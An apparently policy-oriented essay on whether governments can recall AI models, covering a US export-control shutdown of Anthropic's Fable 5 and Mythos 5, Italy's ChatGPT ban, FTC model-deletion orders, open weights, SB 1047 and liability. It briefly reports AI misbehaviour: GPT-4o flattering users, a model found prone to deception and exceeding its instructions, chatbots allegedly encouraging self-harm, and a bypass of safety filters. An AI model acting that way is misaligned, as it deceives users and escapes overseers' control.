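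The government might reply that giving access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because rivals can copy the model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found this unpersuasive. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but export rules don't treat showing a foreigner that version as an export.

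*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) was more sympathetic and called the legal framework "facially plausible". The rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But that would justify barring all foreigners from the whole model only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, so the legal question depends on the disputed technical one.

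Legion LegalTech, a Californian customer with developers in Canada, sued over the order on 23 June and called the harm to its business "existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted from the court. Kessler later confirmed to Congress that no other department had formally reviewed the order, and said the law did not require such a review.

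### Critics at home and allies abroad

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, complained that the department had acted without notice or published criteria. It also pointed out that an American could have passed Fable 5's answers to a foreigner. It worried more that any later administration could use the same tool against any company it disliked. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave critics some reason to be suspicious by linking the order to the Pentagon's separate dispute with Anthropic, although the administration said the two were unrelated. A government can't easily dispel such suspicion when it publishes neither its criteria nor its evidence.

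Two critics of AI regulation, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, predicted that companies would "slow-walk new models", as quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026). In the Transformer essay *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a writer who had backed every serious attempt at reviewable oversight of AI also criticized the shutdown, saying it had not improved safety.

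Allied governments lost access along with everyone else. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing the models when they were withdrawn. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web (2026). The EU had been offered Mythos only days before, after weeks of negotiation (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation relying on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight" (quoted in Just Security, *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*). A week before the order, Trump had signed a memorandum meant to ensure that no company could cut off the American military's access to AI models.

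Christakis (2026) argued in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them, since it may have reflected a real security concern. Americans lost access too, which supports this view. But the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were all American, so allies had some reason to feel that they came second.

### Italy and ChatGPT

Italy had ordered a restriction on a chatbot three years earlier, for different reasons. On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversation titles and some subscribers' payment details to other people. Ten days later, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante said that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, seemed to have no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models,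 gave out false information about people, and did not check whether users were old enough. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

The Garante then published a list of conditions, most of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain its use of data, let people object to it, offer a way to correct or erase false information, and ask users their age. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April with a fuller privacy notice, an objection form and an age question that a child could answer falsely. The model stayed in use in other countries throughout, and OpenAI did not have to retrain it.

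In December 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over the same matters and ordered it to run a public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026. By then, Italians had been using the revised service for almost three years. An emergency order can change a product long before a court decides whether the regulator was right, so quick review matters a lot to companies that receive one.

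Italy's ban delayed some use of ChatGPT without stopping it. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries who posted their code on the website GitHub. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Google searches and use of Tor, software that hides a user's location, indicated that more people were getting round the block, but the study can't show how many of these programmers did so.

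### DeepSeek and Grok

A regulator has less influence over a company that does little business in its country. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese company DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The app was already unavailable in Italian app stores, but people who had installed it could keep using it.

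South Korea's privacy regulator achieved more with a narrower request. In February 2025, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in the country on the regulator's recommendation. The regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without consent. Existing users kept the app and the website still worked, so the app was withdrawn but not recalled. Downloads resumed in late April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

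In January 2026, Malaysia blocked network access to Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Users could get past the block with a virtual private network or by changing an internet setting. Malaysia restored access within two weeks, after the company added safeguards.

### Orders to delete a model

The FTC's remedy, algorithmic disgorgement, is meant to stop companies from profiting from data they should not have had. A company that trained a model on such data would keep most of the benefit if it deleted only the data.

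The first well-known case was in 2019, when the FTC ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete the data it had collected from tens of millions of Facebook profiles through a personality quiz, along with any algorithms or equations derived from that data. The company was already bankrupt and did not contest the case.

Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, was still in business when it settled in 2021. It had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The settlement required it to delete the photos from closed accounts, the facial data it had taken without consent, and the models it had built with users' photos.

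In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case about a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. They paid $1.5 million and had to delete data collected without parents' permission, along with any algorithms built from it.

The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid came closer to a recall for poor safety, because the agency objected to how the company's facial recognition system affected customers as well as to how the company handled their data. The system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, especially in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid had to delete its images of customers and any models built from them, tell outside companies to do the same, and stop using facial recognition for security for five years.

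Outsiders can't easily check that a company has complied with an order to delete a model. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, and the FTC can demand records and go to court if it suspects the statement is false. But a sworn statement can't prove that nobody kept a copy of the model or used it to train a new one.

No FTC order has covered a large general-purpose model. A company that deletes a face-matching program loses one product, but deleting the model behind ChatGPT over one unlawful dataset would affect millions of users and many other businesses. A judge would probably ask whether retraining or a fine would be enough. Most of the FTC's cases ended in settlements, so judges have had few chances to rule on the limits of deletion orders.

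The FTC has recently moved in the other direction. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for a review of past FTC orders that might burden AI innovation. That December, the FTC cancelled a 2024 order that had barred the company Rytr from selling an AI tool for writing customer reviews. In March 2026, it settled with the dating site OkCupid over nearly three million users' photos that had gone to an AI company. The settlement did not require the deletion of any model.

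### Did the orders reduce harm?

| Case | Legal ground | Evidence made public | Speed | Reach | Route back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US | Export control | Very little from the government | Under five hours | Worldwide | Private talks, new classifier, promises to cooperate |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Data protection | Published order with reasons | About a day | Italy, with workarounds | Published list of changes |
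| DeepSeek, Italy | Data protection | Published order with reasons | Two days after first questions | New app users, mainly | Would have had to accept EU law |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | Data protection | Findings published later | Within weeks | New downloads only | Revised privacy policy |
| FTC deletion orders | Consumer and children's privacy law | Published complaints | Often years after the conduct | The company's own models | None for the deleted model |

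The American order was the fastest and reached furthest, but it came with the least public evidence. The Garante acted almost as quickly and still published its reasons and conditions, so urgency alone doesn't explain the US government's secrecy. Some of the technical details might have helped attackers if published, but the criteria for lifting the order would not have.

Italy can most clearly claim a benefit, because people gained a way to object to OpenAI's use of their data. It is doubtful that children were any safer, given the age question. The FTC's orders mostly came too late to stop the harm. By then, Cambridge Analytica had closed, Everalbum had shut its app, and Rite Aid had stopped using facial recognition in 2020. The value of the orders is in deterring other companies, and that effect is hard to measure.

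The Fable 5 order had a real benefit only if it prevented attacks that other models could not have supported just as well. Nobody has published evidence that it did, and defenders lost a useful tool for more than two weeks. The new classifier is an improvement, but Amazon had already reported the bypass to Anthropic, which might have fixed it without an order. The main evidence that it would not have is Sacks's claim that Amodei refused to fix it. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the repair and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

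## Can a recall work on a general-purpose model, and would liability or voluntary fixes do better?

A recall can work for a hosted general-purpose model, though a narrower restriction will often be enough and cause less disruption. It can't fully work for an open-weight model, because nobody can retrieve all the copies. Lawsuits compensate victims, which a recall does not, but they come late and are a weak deterrent when losses could exceed what the company can pay. Companies have voluntarily withdrawn faulty models within days, mostly when the fault was embarrassing and easy to fix.

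### One fault, thousands of products

Suppose a hospital uses a hosted model to summarise patients' notes, a bank uses it to spot fraud, and thousands of small firms have built products on it. Somebody then finds that it can help design a pathogen. Hardly any of these customers do work involving pathogens, but a recall takes the model from all of them, and some of the small firms have nothing left to sell. The disruption is certain and immediate, but regulators can only guess how much harm the recall prevents. If rival models have the same fault, the danger may remain as users switch to them.

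A recall also becomes more disruptive the longer people have used the model. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days in 2022, before anyone relied on them. A regulator might never be willing to recall a model that hospitals have used for two years.

American courts have heard a similar objection about oil rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, the government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. As Perez recounts, a judge blocked the order because it assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government then issued a second order with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

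Businesses that depend on one model already face much of the risk that a recall would pose, because providers retire and change models themselves. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested four commercial models in September 2025 and went back a year later. Providers had retired two of them and removed another from the access route used for the tests, and the fourth behaved differently under the same name. Providers had promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes, but gave less than they had promised in both cases that Facchini could check. A planned retirement usually comes with a successor model and a recall may not, but a firm that can't survive losing its model is at risk even if regulators have no power to recall it.

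### Measures short of a recall

The better answer to the objection is that a regulator or provider rarely has to choose between doing nothing and shutting a model down completely. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, sorted the possible responses into five groups, ending with shutdown. They also recommended that providers and customers agree on fallbacks in advance, at least where an interruption could endanger people. Each response needs a different fallback, which could be continued access for a pre-approved list of customers, an earlier model, ordinary software, or human staff.

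| Measure | Examples | Who loses what | Fallback needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block suspects, or admit only approved customers | Blocked users lose everything | A quick way to appeal, and a list of essential customers drawn up beforehand |
| Limits on frequency | Cap requests per hour | Heavy users slow down | A reserved quota for emergency services and the like |
| Limits on capabilities | Filter outputs, stop customers retraining the model, shorten the text it can handle | Everyone loses some functions | Another tool or a specialist for the blocked task |
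| Limits on uses | Bar high-stakes applications or web browsing | Particular products stop | The software or staff that did the job before |
| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market, power it off or delete it | Everyone loses everything | An earlier version without the fault, a rival's model, or people |

In the pathogen case, a provider might filter biological outputs without affecting the hospital or the bank. But this works only if the filter can recognise dangerous requests, and if attackers have learned to disguise them, adding another filter may not help. O'Brien and colleagues imagined such a case, in which users of a leaked model generate attacks faster than a company can patch its filters. The company considers keeping approved customers connected, but shuts the model down for everyone because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

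The Fable 5 case fell between these extremes. It ended with a limit on users and then a better filter. An order that required only those measures from the start would have spared many customers.

A recall power for hosted models therefore seems workable if the law requires the regulator to explain why a narrower measure would fail. Regulators would also need to know which customers can't safely lose access to the model, and providers are better placed than regulators to collect that information before an emergency.

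### Why nobody can recall open weights

An open-weight model is a set of files. Anyone who has downloaded them can copy them, run the model offline, and train it further, including to remove its safeguards. In 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights publicly. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the model kept circulating, and programmers soon had it running on laptops. O'Brien and colleagues left open models out of their scheme because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable".

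An order could still make the developer take down the official download and stop issuing updates, and make sites such as Hugging Face remove their copies. Cloud companies, whose computers run most large deployments, could refuse to run the model. Banks, hospitals and other commercial users would mostly comply too, since they have lawyers and regulators can easily find them.

Criminals and hostile governments would keep their copies, so the order would help least with deliberate misuse and most with faults that hurt ordinary users, such as bad medical advice in a commercial app. Modified copies would be a problem even on cooperative sites. A 2025 US law gives platforms 48 hours to remove reported intimate images posted without consent and to look for identical copies. Hosts could match model files in a similar way, but a little further training changes the file and, Perez notes, can make the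 new model hard to recognise.

People who accept all this still disagree about what to do. Some want checks before release, because a mistake is permanent. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has argued that open models carry risks of irreversible harm that a ban in the terms of service can't fix, according to Kohler's *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024). Others favour staged release. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing larger versions over nine months while it watched for misuse. This works only if problems appear before the last stage. Others would put duties on hosting sites and cloud companies. Defenders of open release would rather accept that the models are out and protect the things they might be used to attack, for instance by patching software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

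Checks before release make the most sense for models that might help someone kill large numbers of people, because no action after release will be enough. For weaker models, the burden on researchers and small companies is harder to justify. Both arguments are weaker if an open-weight model from another country can already do the same thing, as Kimi K2.7 could with the flaws in the Fable 5 dispute.

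### California's SB 1047

California came close to enacting a shutdown requirement in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than $100 million of computing power, and some expensive modifications of them. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined this as stopping the training of the model, the model itself if "controlled by a developer", and all derivatives the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to describe when it would shut the model down and consider the risk that doing so would disrupt critical infrastructure.

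An amendment added the words about control. In June, the definition still covered "a covered model" without saying whose, which alarmed people who publish open models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of that version, said developers would have to shut down only models they controlled, so the open-source community could "rest easy". Legislators also dropped an express power for courts to order a full shutdown or the deletion of a model's weights, leaving the attorney general to seek an ordinary injunction. The bill gave no official the power to order a recall directly.

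Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill anyway, arguing that the state should regulate harmful uses, not the development of models. OpenAI added that national security was a federal matter. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, wrote that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who was reportedly founding an AI company, warned that nobody would build on a model that its developer could switch off. *SB 1047 is Amended*, a post in the critic's newsletter Hyperdimensional, still called the bill "a kind of purgatory for open models" after some of the changes.

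Supporters answered that the bill let companies write their own safety plans. Bengio called the bill "a bare minimum for effective regulation", and Anthropic gave it measured support after legislators adopted some of the company's suggestions (Kohler summarises both sides).

Li's warning was weaker after the amendment, since a developer had no duty to disable copies that other people had downloaded. It still had some force because a separate clause would have required operators of computing clusters to be able to shut down computers that a customer was using to train or run models, including open ones. But the clause applied only to customers renting enough computing power to train a covered model, far more than it takes to run a copy.

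Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill singled out the largest models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He mentioned neither the shutdown duty nor open models, so the veto is poor evidence that either was unworkable.

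### What lawsuits can and can't do

The case for ex post liability is that regulators know little about what a model might do, whereas a court judges harm that has already happened, with evidence from both sides. Liability compensates the victim, lets other customers keep the product, and gives companies a financial reason to avoid mistakes, all without a new agency.

Liability is slow. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued that October. A federal judge allowed product-liability claims to proceed in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, nearly two years after his death. Settlements also leave legal questions unresolved, including how to prove that a chatbot's words caused what a person did.

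A company can lose no more in a lawsuit than it is worth. A firm worth $5 billion would lose the same amount to a $10 billion claim as to a $100 billion one, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the worse disaster. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could price the risk.

EU law will soon make it easier for people harmed by defective AI systems to win compensation. A new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims won't have to prove negligence, and if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume that the product was defective or that it caused the damage. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not defamation or discrimination. Courts may also take a recall into account when deciding whether a product was defective, so a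 recall can strengthen a victim's claim. The European Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw a separate proposal on AI liability.

American law is less settled. States mostly set their own product liability law, and courts are still working out when a chatbot counts as a product. The AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill of September 2025, would settle the question for AI systems nationally.

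In California, people who prefer lawsuits to recalls often didn't support stronger liability when they had the chance. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue for damages and would have voided contracts that shifted liability onto customers. Part of the opposition was to liability itself. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that startups feared companies like Meta would stop sharing their models to avoid liability. SB 53, which California passed a year later, imposes no new liability for harm caused by AI, according to a California State Senate press release. A company can consistently accept liability for its own product and reject it for a copy that a stranger has modified, but anyone who offers lawsuits as the alternative to recall should be able to name a liability law they would accept.

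### Comparing the penalties

To illustrate how differently these threats work, consider a hypothetical company with worldwide revenue of €10 billion a year, €4 billion of it from one model.

- **An 18-day suspension**, about as long as Fable 5's, costs €4 billion × 18 ÷ 365, or roughly €197 million in revenue.
- **The maximum 3 percent fine** under the EU's AI Act costs €300 million.
- **A damages award** of €50 million, which the company thinks it has a one-in-five chance of having to pay, has an expected cost of €10 million, probably several years away.

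The suspension would cost more than the maximum fine for any company that earns over 61 percent of its revenue from the suspended model. In this example, it would also cost more than the fine if it lasted 28 days. Under Stuart Russell's proposal, the suspension would last until the company proved it had solved the problem, so the pressure on the company would keep growing.

These figures are rough. Lost revenue isn't the same as lost profit, regulators seldom impose the maximum fine, customers who leave during a suspension may not come back, and damages could be far larger if thousands of victims sued. Still, the example suggests that suspension is a strong incentive mainly for companies that depend on one model. Suspension is also the only one of the three that directly penalises customers, and only the damages go to victims.

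### What companies do without an order

OpenAI's handling of a bad update in April 2025 is the best example in favour of voluntary fixes. The company finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April. Users soon noticed that it flattered them absurdly and praised terrible ideas. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days later and the next day began a rollback, which took about 24 hours. No regulator would have acted as quickly. But OpenAI later acknowledged that some of its testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, and that it had released the update because other tests looked good and users in trials seemed to like it.

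But that August, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, and users who had grown attached to the older model protested. Within about a day, Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised to bring it back for paying customers. Later that month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Whatever the courts decide, customer pressure is an unreliable guide to safety when some customers are attached to a product that others blame for harm.

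In October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's open-weight model Gemma had invented a sexual misconduct allegation against her. Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, saying the model was meant for developers, not for answering factual questions. Google acted under political pressure, and a private citizen with the same complaint would probably have waited longer. The removal only restricted access to Gemma, because developers could still use it through other routes and anyone who had downloaded it kept their copy.

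In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Tests had found it more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit but argued that a private company should not be the one to decide. Cancelling the model before release was also easier than a recall, because no customers depended on it yet.

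### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

Perez's study of 1,213 incidents gives a broader picture of how common such action is than individual cases can. It found that the system was stopped in 241 incidents and not in the other 972, or about 80 percent. The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, separately recorded what had stopped each system and what could have. Perez set the rules for resolving their disagreements and decided the hardest cases himself.

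Private decisions, such as a company withdrawing its product, accounted for 76 of the 241 stops, more than any other cause. Government agencies accounted for 58, courts for 41, cloud companies and other platforms for 34, and automatic cut-offs for 32. Only 13 of the court orders rested on private claims such as negligence or breach of contract. Liability may still have prevented harm by making companies more careful, but those cases wouldn't appear in a catalogue of failures.

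In 340 of the 972 incidents, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but Perez judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. The share attributed to missing authority ranged from 92 percent for economic harm to 20 percent for physical harm.

These numbers don't directly support recall. The two models' answers matched in about 80 percent of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60 percent on what could have stopped it. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases where the answers matched, he changed five. He also counted deepfakes as a legal gap by rule, and recalling a model would do little about fakes people make with open-weight tools. The database misses unreported harms, and probably many that someone quietly prevented.

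Perez also counted a stop only when it interrupted harm in progress, so withdrawing a product after an accident did not qualify. For example, when a shopping mall took its security robots out of service within days of one hitting a child, Perez recorded no stop. Recalls mostly work by preventing the next injury, so the 80 percent figure is weak evidence of how often they would help. Chatbots account for 18 of the 51 physical-harm cases in which the missing element was technology, and most of those 18 involved self-harm or bad medical advice. A regulator could have withdrawn those chatbots from other users afterwards, but only better detection could have interrupted the conversations in time.
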